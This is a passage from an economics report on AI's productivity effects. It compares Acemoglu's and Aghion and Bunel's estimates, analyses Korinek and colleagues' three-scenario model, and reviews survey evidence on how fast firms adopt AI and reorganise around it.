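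Aghion and Bunel have a better case on profitability. The 23 percent reflects costs at the time of the study, so keeping it for a decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If costs fell by 22 percent a year, the recent rate for computing, automation would be profitable in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. If they fell by 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Acemoglu objects that computing is only one of the costs, alongside data and programming, and considers even a 10 percent yearly fall in total costs "quite aggressive." A 10 percent fall would make automation profitable in 30 percent of exposed tasks and raise the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. Some decline over ten years seems very likely, so the right share is probably above 23 percent, but the 50 percent share assumes that total costs fall as fast as computing costs.

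The higher labor saving comes from the same three experiments. Aghion and Bunel include the programmers. For customer service, they use the gain of about 25 percent that staff reached after several months with the assistant, while Acemoglu uses the 14 percent average. The higher figure is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, since workers will have time to learn the tools.

With the lowest value for every input, Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year, and with the highest they get 1.24. They also use history to estimate that AI would add 1.3 points a year to productivity growth if it matched the electricity wave of the 1920s in Europe, and 0.8 points if it matched the American computer boom. These figures are close to their estimate of 0.68, but they are weak evidence about AI itself, because the comparison assumes that AI belongs in the same class as electricity.

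Cheaper computing and wider use raise the estimate even if AI's abilities don't improve. Suppose firms used AI in the whole 60 percent of GDP that Aghion and Bunel count as exposed, and saved only the 27 percent of labor seen in the early experiments. The formula gives a TFP gain of 8.7 percent, more than Aghion and Bunel's own estimate. The assumption about use is extreme, but the labor savings come from experiments with chatbots from 2023 or earlier.

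Such an economy would still get a level gain. Aghion and Bunel expect the faster growth to end once AI is used throughout the economy. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, combines task-level effects with gradual adoption and gets a similar pattern. According to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), the group projects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055, with a peak contribution of 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. The second 1.5 percent takes twenty years, so the yearly contribution must fall after the peak. Apollo's summary is only a rough guide, since it lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, well below the 0.68 in their paper.

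Other models give results in the same range. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) report published predictions of 0.1 to about 1 percentage point of labor productivity growth a year, and mention AGI as a separate possibility. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) later modeled the gains industry by industry and estimated up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth. The Stone Center's comparison also includes the three-scenario model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, in which the most extreme case reaches 13.4 percent in six years.

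### Old evidence and newer AI

The experiments behind both estimates tested chatbots and coding assistants from 2023 or earlier. The exposure figure also includes software that developers could build on the language models of the time. But Acemoglu set aside a more speculative measure of what such systems might eventually do, so the calculation holds AI's ability roughly fixed for ten years.

AI agents, which work toward a goal on their own, are the clearest reason to revise the inputs. An interview article on CuencaHighLife calls them one of the biggest technical leaps since Acemoglu's paper. An agent can complete whole assignments that a chatbot could only help with, which can raise both exposure and the labor saved per task. Doubling both of Acemoglu's figures, to 40 percent exposure and a 54 percent labor saving, gives a TFP gain of 2.7 percent over the decade if the share profitable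 to automate stays at 23 percent. That is four times the original estimate but still less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu accepts that AI is impressive. In October 2026 he posted a series of questions about it on Twitter, which the economist Joshua Gans answered one by one. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reproduces the posts, in which Acemoglu wrote of "impressive capabilities" and called AI "potentially very important and transformative."

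His doubts are about how soon firms will adopt AI. In August he told Fortune (2026) that AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. He pointed out that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed. Employment is an imperfect measure of adoption, though, since a firm can use AI to handle more customers with the same staff.

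Acemoglu makes the argument at greater length in a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He expects AI to fully replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years, because it is not yet reliable or general enough to automate whole jobs and because organizations change slowly. One of his examples is the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers benefited little for two decades because of company takeovers, compatibility problems and a poor fit with the market.

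The new forecast of nearly 5 percent counts only work that AI fully replaces, while the 4.6 percent in the 2024 paper also includes work that AI merely assists. If AI replaced that much work and assisted with much more, the affected share would be well above 4.6 percent and the productivity gain would be larger than in the paper.

Another of Acemoglu's reported warnings is hard to reconcile with slow replacement. *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026), a summary of a *60 Minutes* program, lists him among economists who think unemployment could triple within a decade on the present course. If the rate started at four percent, another eight percent of the workforce would be unemployed.

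### Where the formula breaks down

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes because it weights each task by its starting share of GDP. Suppose AI cut the cost of a fifth of all work by 90 percent. Acemoglu's model uses an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5, which means that the cheaper work is a poor substitute for the rest. As the affected work gets cheaper, its share of costs shrinks from 20 percent to about 7, and further savings on it add less to productivity. Hulten's formula uses the starting share throughout and gives a productivity gain of 58 percent, while the full model gives 34 percent. If the cost fell by only 14 percent, the gains would be 3.2 and 3.1 percent. The formula is therefore adequate for Acemoglu's inputs, but not for estimating what happens when AI makes a large part of the economy's work nearly free.

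The calculation excludes new products and new kinds of work because they don't yet have a share of GDP. Acemoglu accepts that they could add more than all the savings on existing tasks. One of his examples is AI that gives electricians immediate, reliable help with unfamiliar equipment. He left such gains out because they are hard to measure and because he believes developers are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. The second reason is a judgment about companies' priorities, which could change within the decade.

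Some new products would raise GDP and leave people worse off. Acemoglu uses a study in which American college students would have to be paid $53 a month on average to give up TikTok or Instagram, but would pay $19 to have everyone they know leave. From this he calculates that harmful AI products worth 2 percent of GDP could reduce welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent. He calls the calculation very speculative.

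The calculation also leaves out reorganization. An estimate of what electric motors would save American factories on power would have missed the gains from redesigning the buildings. An experiment in which one worker does an old task with a new tool misses such gains too. But reorganizing costs money and takes time. Acemoglu cites research on digital technologies in which productivity stays flat for at least twenty years while firms adjust, so over a single decade, leaving out reorganization could make his estimate too high instead of too low.

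For heavy industry, a more serious omission may be AI that improves tasks machines already do, such as inventory control and automated quality inspection. Acemoglu leaves these out because generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those earlier machines took over. In his discussion of Acemoglu's paper, Hémous (2025) lists AI's role in already automated tasks among the reasons the estimates are so uncertain. A chemical plant with few workers has little labor to save, but better control of its equipment could still cut its costs.

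The theorem also assumes competitive markets. Aghion and Bunel worry that the few large companies controlling data and computing power will keep new firms out, which would make the gains smaller than the formula implies.

Neither estimate includes AI that speeds up research. Acemoglu thinks large effects of this kind are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel expect them to raise the growth rate permanently but give no figure, and they point out that someone still has to test the millions of new materials an AI system can suggest. Acemoglu also leaves out the case where AI quickly transforms the whole economy, which he can't rule out but sees no evidence for. He expects AGI to differ in kind from the modest gain he estimates. If developers achieve it, it will be "goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs," he said in remarks reported by The Logic.

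## Three scenarios in one model: which inputs make the difference

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a working paper that uses the same equations to model a modest, a substantial and an extreme AI scenario for the United States up to the start of 2030. The resulting AI boom ranges from small to enormous. Only the inputs change between scenarios, so a reader can trace each difference in the results to an input value. It is hard to tell why other outlooks disagree, because they differ in method as well as in assumptions.

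The publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to a company that sells AI. Korinek heads Anthropic's studies of the economics of transformative AI, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Anthropic gains if readers take 15 percent growth seriously, which is a reason to check the inputs. This is fairly easy because the authors list every input with its source and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

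### The five inputs

Like Acemoglu's model, this one treats the economy as a collection of tasks, but it counts each performance of a task separately. For example, AI might chart patients' vital signs on some hospital wards but not on others (adapted from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive explorer that accompanies the paper).

The model also divides workers into those in cognitive occupations and everyone else. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4 percent of workers, and AI affects only tasks in these occupations. Robotics is left for later versions, so electricians, cooks and drivers go on working as before.

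Five inputs describe what AI does to production. The affected share is the part of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can do or help with. Diffusion is the part of that work in which people actually use AI. The gain per use is the increase in output for the same cost, expressed as a logarithm, so 0.30 means 35 percent more output, 0.45 means 57 percent more, and 0.80 means 2.2 times as much. The automation share is the part of AI use in which AI does the task without a worker. The last input is the number of new tasks for people per task that AI automates.

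| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Log gain per use | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | as in 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Some evidence supports the starting values. For the affected share, Korinek and colleagues use a measure of how much of each occupation's time goes to tasks for which people use Claude at work. The measure misses other companies' AI and counts assistance at half weight, so the starting value of 0.14 is probably low. For diffusion, they start from Census Bureau surveys in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, then lower the figure to 10 percent because a firm that uses AI may use it on only a few tasks.

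The values for 2030 are assumptions. The affected share spans the range in the study by Eloundou and colleagues, which is also the source of Acemoglu's 20 percent. The modest automation share of 0.50 matches how people now use Claude's chat product, where they hand over the whole task about half the time. Among developers who build Claude into their own software, the figure is about three quarters. The modest figure for new tasks has a precedent in the period from 1987 to 2017, when the American economy created about half as many new tasks as it automated, but the extreme case's figure of zero has no historical precedent.

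Multiplying the affected share by diffusion gives the part of all work that AI does or helps with. It was 1.4 percent in mid-2026. By 2030 it reaches 4 percent in the modest case, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. The extreme case requires a 21-fold increase in three and a half years.

### The results

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
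|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest case, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth, spread over several years. In the substantial case, growth is a little faster than the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The median American's answers in the paper's survey lead to roughly this case. The 15.4 percent in the extreme case is a logarithmic rate, equal to ordinary growth of 16.6 percent a year, which would multiply output tenfold in 15 years if it continued.

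Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, though, and two of their inputs have ceilings. AI can affect at most the 62.4 percent of work that is cognitive, and people can use it for at most all of that work. At a gain of 0.80 per use, reaching both ceilings would raise TFP by about 30 percent, a little over twice the extreme case's figure for 2030. The boom would then fade unless each use kept becoming more productive or AI greatly accelerated research. AI's effect on research adds very little in this model. Most of the 15 percent is a large level gain that arrives within a few years.

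The authors expect almost all of the divergence between the scenarios to come after 2027, because all three start from the same figures for AI's reach and use. Weak growth in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence against the extreme case. Korinek suggests watching the inputs instead. He told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, diffusion and the gains per use are rising.

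Workers fare very differently depending on their occupation. In the extreme case, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level, and pay in those occupations ends up 11.5 percent below the no-AI path. Pay in all other occupations ends up 33.6 percent above that path, because demand for workers such as electricians and nurses' aides rises in a much richer economy and AI has not made them more productive. Total labor income hardly changes, so nearly all of the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital.

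The unemployment figures also depend on assumptions about how quickly wages adjust and how easily people change occupations. If cognitive wages could fall at once, unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent in the extreme case, but their pay would be 42 percent below the no-AI path. GDP would be 36.6 percent above that path, instead of 32.4 percent. Sticky wages therefore affect who bears the losses much more than they affect total output.

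### Swapping one input at a time

For TFP, the model comes down to nearly the same multiplication that Acemoglu used:

TFP gain ≈ labor's share of income × affected share × diffusion × log gain per use

In the substantial case, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3.2 percent. It gives 0.7 percent in the modest case and 14.4 percent in the extreme one. The full model's results are close, at 0.7 percent in the modest case, 3.1 percent in the substantial case and 13.4 percent in the extreme case. The formula overshoots in the extreme case because work that becomes much cheaper also shrinks as a share of costs.

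The modest case nearly repeats Acemoglu's calculation, with similar inputs. The main difference is that Acemoglu's gain of 0.66 percent takes ten years, while the modest case reaches 0.7 percent between 2024 and 2030.

The table below shows a first-order calculation made for this report. It starts from the modest case and raises one or more inputs to their extreme values, leaving the rest unchanged.

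| Inputs raised to their extreme value | TFP gain by 2030 |
|---|---|
| None (the modest case) | 0.7% |
| Affected share | 1.8% |
| Log gain per use | 1.9% |
| Diffusion | 2.2% |
| Affected share and gain per use | 4.8% |
| Affected share and diffusion | 5.4% |
| Diffusion and gain per use | 5.8% |
| All three (the extreme case) | 14.4% |

Between the modest and the extreme case, the affected share rises 2.5-fold, the gain per use about 2.7-fold and diffusion threefold. Multiplied together, these increases raise the result by a factor of 20. A forecaster who is somewhat more optimistic about all three inputs can therefore predict an enormous boom without making any single assumption that looks outlandish compared with a cautious forecaster's.

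Two of the three inputs, the affected share and the gain per use, describe how good AI is. If both reach their extreme values while diffusion stays at 20 percent, TFP rises by 4.8 percent, a third of the extreme result. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects something close to this combination of strong AI and slow adoption. In an NPR report that Michigan Public carried, he said the technology will "get really, really good" but "make its way into the economy more slowly." On these numbers, very capable AI that firms adopt slowly would still give a better decade than the modest case, but growth would fall far short of 15 percent.

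Diffusion can also raise TFP considerably without much better AI. Suppose AI stays at the modest case's abilities, with a fifth of all work within reach and a gain of 0.30 per use, but people eventually use it everywhere it helps. The formula then gives a TFP gain of 3.6 percent, slightly more than in the substantial case. This is an upper limit for such AI, and it is probably too high because people tend to adopt a tool first where it saves the most.

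The swaps treat the inputs as independent, which they aren't. Firms will adopt AI faster if it doubles output than if it adds a third, and a system that can connect itself to a company's records needs less help from the IT department. Better AI could therefore raise all three inputs at once. The calculation shows how much each input contributes once it has changed, but not how much of the rise in diffusion would result from better AI.

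### Why GDP rises more than productivity

In the extreme case, TFP is 13.4 percent above the no-AI path and GDP is 32.4 percent above it. Most of the difference comes from capital, which the automation share affects. That share does not appear in the TFP formula, which includes only the size of the saving. But when AI replaces a clerk, the employer stops paying a salary and starts paying for computers and software. The whole cost of the task moves from labor to capital, even if the saving is small, so the economy needs more capital.

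In the extreme case, which produces the largest boom in the paper, investment raises output more than productivity does. The capital stock is 56 percent larger than without AI. In a simple growth accounting exercise, this extra capital adds about 21 percentage points to output on a log scale, and TFP adds about 13.

How much capital appears depends on what the owners of capital earn. Korinek and colleagues assume that for every percent by which the price of renting capital rises, the capital stock grows by 3 percent. They vary this figure, the elasticity of capital supply, while leaving the other inputs alone:

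| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (main case) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP gain, substantial case | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| GDP gain, extreme case | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Average wage, extreme case | −9.2% | 9.7% | 18.3% | 30.1% |

In the extreme case, the same AI, used just as widely, raises GDP by 21 to 43 percent, depending on how easily the economy adds capital. Whether average pay rises or falls can also depend on this. When capital is scarce, its owners collect most of the benefit, and displaced workers don't get the cheap, plentiful equipment that would raise their pay in other jobs.

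A value of 3 is high for such a short period, and the paper acknowledges that five years of saving at historical rates would imply less. It justifies the value on the grounds that automated office work needs mostly computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance from anywhere in the world. The long-run research it draws on supports a value of about 6, but over decades.

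Without AI, the model's capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP, and GDP at the start of 2030 is about $33.6 trillion in the figures Brown charts. Making that stock 56 percent larger would take roughly $65 trillion on top of ordinary investment. This is about half of everything the United States would produce between mid-2026 and 2030, including the extra output from the boom. Even the low elasticity of 1 implies about $39 trillion of extra capital. Foreign investors could supply some of the money, but someone would still have to make the chips and build the data centers and power stations. The need for so much capital is a serious objection to the extreme case's timetable, and better AI software alone would not remove it.

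Part of the GDP gain depends on replacing workers. If displaced people moved straight into new jobs, the extreme inputs would raise GDP by about 43 percent. If AI were just as capable and widespread, but the automation share and supply of new tasks came from the modest case, the gain would fall to about 24 percent. Both figures are again this text's own calculations, using the paper's equations. An economy in which AI mostly helps people could still see a very large gain in the level of GDP, with far less of the income going to capital.

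Workers can also lose a lot with much weaker AI. When the substantial case's AI is combined in the model with 90 percent automation, no new tasks, difficult job changes and scarce capital, GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would have been without AI.

### Does the extreme case assume AGI?

In the extreme case, AI does about 30 percent of all work and no physical work. This is roughly half of what cognitive workers did in 2025, and people in the model still do about half of office work without AI in 2030. In the explorer, however, Anthropic describes AI as more productive than people at "the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks" and doing nearly all of them autonomously. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, summarizes the case in similar words. A reader could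 easily conclude from these descriptions that people have almost stopped doing office work by 2030.

AI's capabilities matter more for the definition of AGI. The affected share of 0.5 corresponds to 80 percent of cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues compare the public's expectations with their scenarios using a list of eight tasks, which range from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. A share of 0.5 corresponds to AI that can do about seven of them. The second-hardest task is running a small online business profitably with no employees.

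AGI, as used here, means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, so AI that can't do a fifth of it is not AGI. That fifth could include work that depends on long memory, judgment in unfamiliar situations or a client's trust in a particular person. A system with these gaps would fail Legg's test for AGI but still fit the extreme case.

The other inputs suggest that the change would require something closer to AGI. With 90 percent automation, AI completes most of its assignments without a worker, so it must be reliable enough that nobody needs to check each one. The assumption that no new tasks appear for workers requires even more capable AI. After earlier waves of automation, people moved to new work that the machines couldn't do. If no new cognitive work appears for them, the most likely reason is that AI can do the new tasks too, which would require it to be quite general. Raising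 diffusion from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years probably also requires AI that helps with its own installation.

The paper compares the extreme case with the literature on AGI and growth, including *AI 2027*. Anthropic adds that this case "would likely require recursively self-improving AI," meaning AI that helps to build better AI. The equations don't include this process. Instead, the paper treats its results as part of the gain per use, which is set by hand. The model therefore shows what follows if AI becomes this useful by 2030, for whatever reason. It can't show that self-improvement leads to 15 percent growth, or that growth this fast requires it.

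Much of the case for AGI here comes from the deadline. If GDP reached 32 percent above the no-AI path in 2040 instead of 2030, growth would average roughly 4 percent a year, about two percentage points more than without AI. Firms would have 14 years to reorganize, and investors would have the same time to build. AI would still have to reach most cognitive work, but it could spread gradually and would not have to deploy itself.

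The substantial case needs much less. About half of cognitive work is within AI's reach, people use it for a fifth, and a worker stays involved in a quarter of those uses. Specialized systems that do bounded tasks under human direction could plausibly achieve this. GDP would be 8.3 percent higher by 2030, and growth in the final year would exceed 5 percent. On these assumptions, a gain in the level of GDP several times as large as Acemoglu's ten-year estimate does not require AGI.

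### What the model leaves out

Nolan points out that the model calculates GDP only from the supply side, assuming that someone buys everything the economy could produce. In reality, 12 percent unemployment would cut household spending, and firms with fewer customers would lay off more people. The extreme case is most exposed to this problem because it combines the highest unemployment with the largest increase in output. The paper states that the model leaves out this feedback, along with business cycles, financial crises, policy responses and catastrophic risks from AI.

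The model leaves out some effects that would make the gains larger. It doesn't include AI improving work that machines already do, such as running a chemical plant, which Hémous also found missing from Acemoglu's estimate. It also omits the extra demand from building data centers. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

According to Anthropic, some reviewers also felt that the extreme case "is better read as a thought experiment than a scenario," while others felt that the modest case understates what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, which challenges the structure of the model, in which cheaper cognitive work always sends workers elsewhere. If demand for software or legal advice grew fast enough as prices fell, firms could hire more programmers and lawyers even while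 AI did more of the work. The model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, but according to the paper, published estimates range from below one to above one.

Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, is also a co-author of the research behind the capital supply assumption. As Nolan reports, he thinks an AI growth explosion needs five things to go right:

- Automation spreads far faster than it ever has before.
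- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- Demand is high enough to absorb the new output.
- No major AI-related cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI begins to improve itself through automated research.

The model's extreme diffusion input assumes that the first condition is met, and its equations assume sufficient demand and no major incident. The gain per use already includes any self-improvement. Only the change in spending works against the boom, because at an elasticity of 0.5 people spend a smaller share of their money on work that AI makes cheaper.

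Moll has backed his doubts with a bet, and Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the terms. He and one partner have staked $240,000 that US GDP per person will not grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, have staked $60,000 that it will. In the extreme case, MacAskill's side would win by the start of 2030.

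## How fast firms adopt AI and reorganise around it

The three-scenario model by Korinek and colleagues assumes that diffusion reaches 20, 40 or 60 percent by 2030. In practice, companies adopt AI in stages. Employees first get access to AI through a subscription or a new feature in software the company already owns, and some start to use it regularly. Later, the company may redesign its work around AI, which changes who does each step and who checks the result. Measurable improvements in output, cost or profit usually come last.

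A factory can give its maintenance engineers a chatbot in a day. Connecting AI to the sensor logs of thirty different machines may take months. Replacing fixed service dates with repairs whenever the AI predicts a fault takes longer, because the shifts, the stock of spare parts and the contracts with the machines' makers all have to change. Forecasts can therefore date adoption years earlier if they count the chatbot than if they count only the new repair schedule.

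### The S-shaped adoption curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the firms with the least use for them remain. Economists often describe this S-shape with the logistic equation:

dA/dt = r × A × (1 − A)

A is the share of firms that have adopted, and r determines how fast adoption spreads. Adoption speeds up early on because each adopter gives other firms an example to copy and gives suppliers a reason to improve the product. Adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of firms.

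Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the results, shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If every firm eventually adopts AI, these figures imply an r of about 0.5 a year. Half of all firms would then use AI by the end of 2028, and 90 percent by 2033. But if only half of firms ever find a use for AI, adoption is already near its midpoint and will start to level off around 2030. Both curves fit the same two points, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early figures.

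If r were 0.5, the model's diffusion input would rise from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 39 percent at the start of 2030, almost exactly its value in the substantial case. The match is only suggestive, because the Census figure is based on firms and the model's input is based on work.

### Breadth and depth

The Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates of firms' AI adoption in late 2025 that ranged from 18 to 78 percent. The lowest comes from the Census survey, which counts all firms equally, whatever their size. The highest comes from an Atlanta Fed survey, which weights firms by employment. Weighting explains only part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the Census survey, employment weights raise the 18 percent to 32 percent. Differences in the questions and in who answered them presumably explain the rest.

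The measured share of firms using AI can depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services," and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). On October 19, 2026, the Bureau changed the question again because of a presidential order, and it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI," according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Trends measured with the same wording are therefore more reliable than comparisons between different wordings. Between February and October 2026, when the wording stayed the same, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 to 41 percent.

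The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that pay for AI at more than half in September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a business payments company whose customers may not be typical of American firms.

All these rates measure how many firms or people use AI at all. The share of their work that involves AI is much lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66 percent of users have it only help with tasks, never do them outright. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the executives' firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

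*Artificial Intelligence*, a regularly updated page of survey results from the polling company Gallup, follows American employees through the first three stages. For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey asked companies about profits.

| Stage | Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employees whose employer has integrated AI | August 2026 | 49% |
| Use | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
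| Use | Employees who use it at least a few times a week | August 2026 | 32% |
| Use | Employees who use it daily | August 2026 | 16% |
| Redesign | Employees at adopting employers who strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done | May 2026 | 14% |
| Gain | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 2026 | 37% |

Daily use is growing fast. It was 10 percent a year earlier, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. It is now 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and between 8 and 17 percent in most other industries.

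Redesign is much rarer than adoption. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 47 percent of employees worked for an organization that had integrated AI in the second quarter of 2026. If 14 percent of them strongly agreed that AI had transformed the work, they made up less than 7 percent of all employees. "Strongly agree" is a demanding standard, but other survey answers show a similar pattern. Frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborate (Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). AI has sped up some of their tasks but left the organization around them largely unchanged.

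Companies that adopt AI without reorganising may waste some of what it can already do. In a randomized trial at Procter & Gamble, individual employees with AI did as well on product innovation problems as whole teams without it. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites the trial as evidence of what AI can do for a worker. A company that gives employees AI but keeps its teams the same size would not get the full saving.

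Few firms report a measurable gain so far. McKinsey's figure of 37 percent had not risen since its previous survey. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. In the Census data, 95.7 percent of firms reported no effect on employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

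Those averages include a small group with large gains. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Nine percent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and by workers' own estimates this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If other workers used AI as intensively, the total could rise several times over even if the technology didn't improve. But many of them have jobs in which today's AI is less useful.

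### Why factories took decades to use electricity

The economic historian Paul David explained a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

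In David's account, existing factories were the main obstacle. Steam-powered plants stood several stories high, with machines packed around the central engine's shafts and belts. The plants still worked, so owners had little reason to scrap them. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but brought few other benefits. The larger gains came with separate motors, which let manufacturers build lighter, single-story plants, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Designing such plants took engineers and architects who had learned how, and the change made most sense for firms that were building a new plant anyway.

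Electric motors' share of power rose from 5 to 50 percent in twenty years, which corresponds to an r of about 0.15, less than a third of the value for AI in the Census survey. This comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading relative to motors, because the figure for motors measures the share of power they supplied. A count of factories with at least one electric motor would have risen much sooner.

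Offices can start using AI without replacing machinery. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, attribute AI's quick start partly to the fact that it runs on existing computers and people can use it without special training. They note that the share of American employees who use AI at work rose from 20 to 40 percent in two years, whereas the personal computer took twenty years to reach most homes. But a bank's approval procedures and forty-year-old software can hold the bank back, much as an old building held back a mill owner. Physical industries have this problem too, and their machines and vehicles are also slow to be replaced.

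### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising costs a firm money before it brings gains. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from production to redesigning the work for two years. Output falls by about 5 percent while the payroll stays the same, so productivity falls too. If output then rises to 8 percent above its old level, the firm needs another 15 months to make up the lost output. Plotted over time, productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in a J shape. Part of the dip can be an accounting effect, since statisticians count the five workers' wages but not the new procedures they create.

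*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for this pattern in manufacturing using two sets of Census data, both covering AI that predates chatbots. The first is a mandatory survey for 2021, in which plant managers answered questions about AI in six functions, including quality control and equipment maintenance, and about technologies such as machine vision. Of some 28,500 plants, 22.8 percent used any AI, according to the companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Managers named cost as the main barrier, followed by the difficulty of finding a use for AI. With the second dataset, the researchers compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, then tracked their growth to 2021.

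The researchers estimated the early loss in three ways:

- Among otherwise similar plants in 2021, those one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33 percent lower TFP. The comparison controls for size, equipment, other digital technology and management practices.
- Within the same firms between 2012 and 2017, an equally large increase in AI use went with a performance loss of about 2 percent.
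- The third method uses a natural experiment. Some plants happened to have AI expertise and others lacked it, which affected whether they adopted. This gives a TFP loss of 44 percent.

The startling last estimate applies only to marginal adopters, the roughly 3 percent of the sample that would not have used AI without that expertise. It also depends on the assumption that the expertise affected productivity only through AI. McElheran and colleagues do not treat the estimate as typical. The two smaller estimates are a better guide to the ordinary adopter, though errors in measuring AI use probably make them too low.

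Other changes suggest that the dip was a real disruption as well as an accounting effect. Plants that adopted AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. The losses were worst in plants at least 25 years old, which had more old routines to disrupt than younger plants did. Many of these older plants dropped routines that had served them well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers, and this explains about half of their fall in TFP.

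The evidence for the upward part of the J-curve is weaker. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 grew faster in sales, employment and labor productivity. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over those four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. But this comparison leaves out firms that failed. It also can't show when the gains overtook the losses, because the researchers don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI.

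A scenario that assumes every firm gets the full saving as soon as it adopts AI will therefore predict the boom too early. If adoption speeds up, more firms will be in the dip at the same time, and national productivity could look worse just as the technology is spreading fastest.

### More code than software

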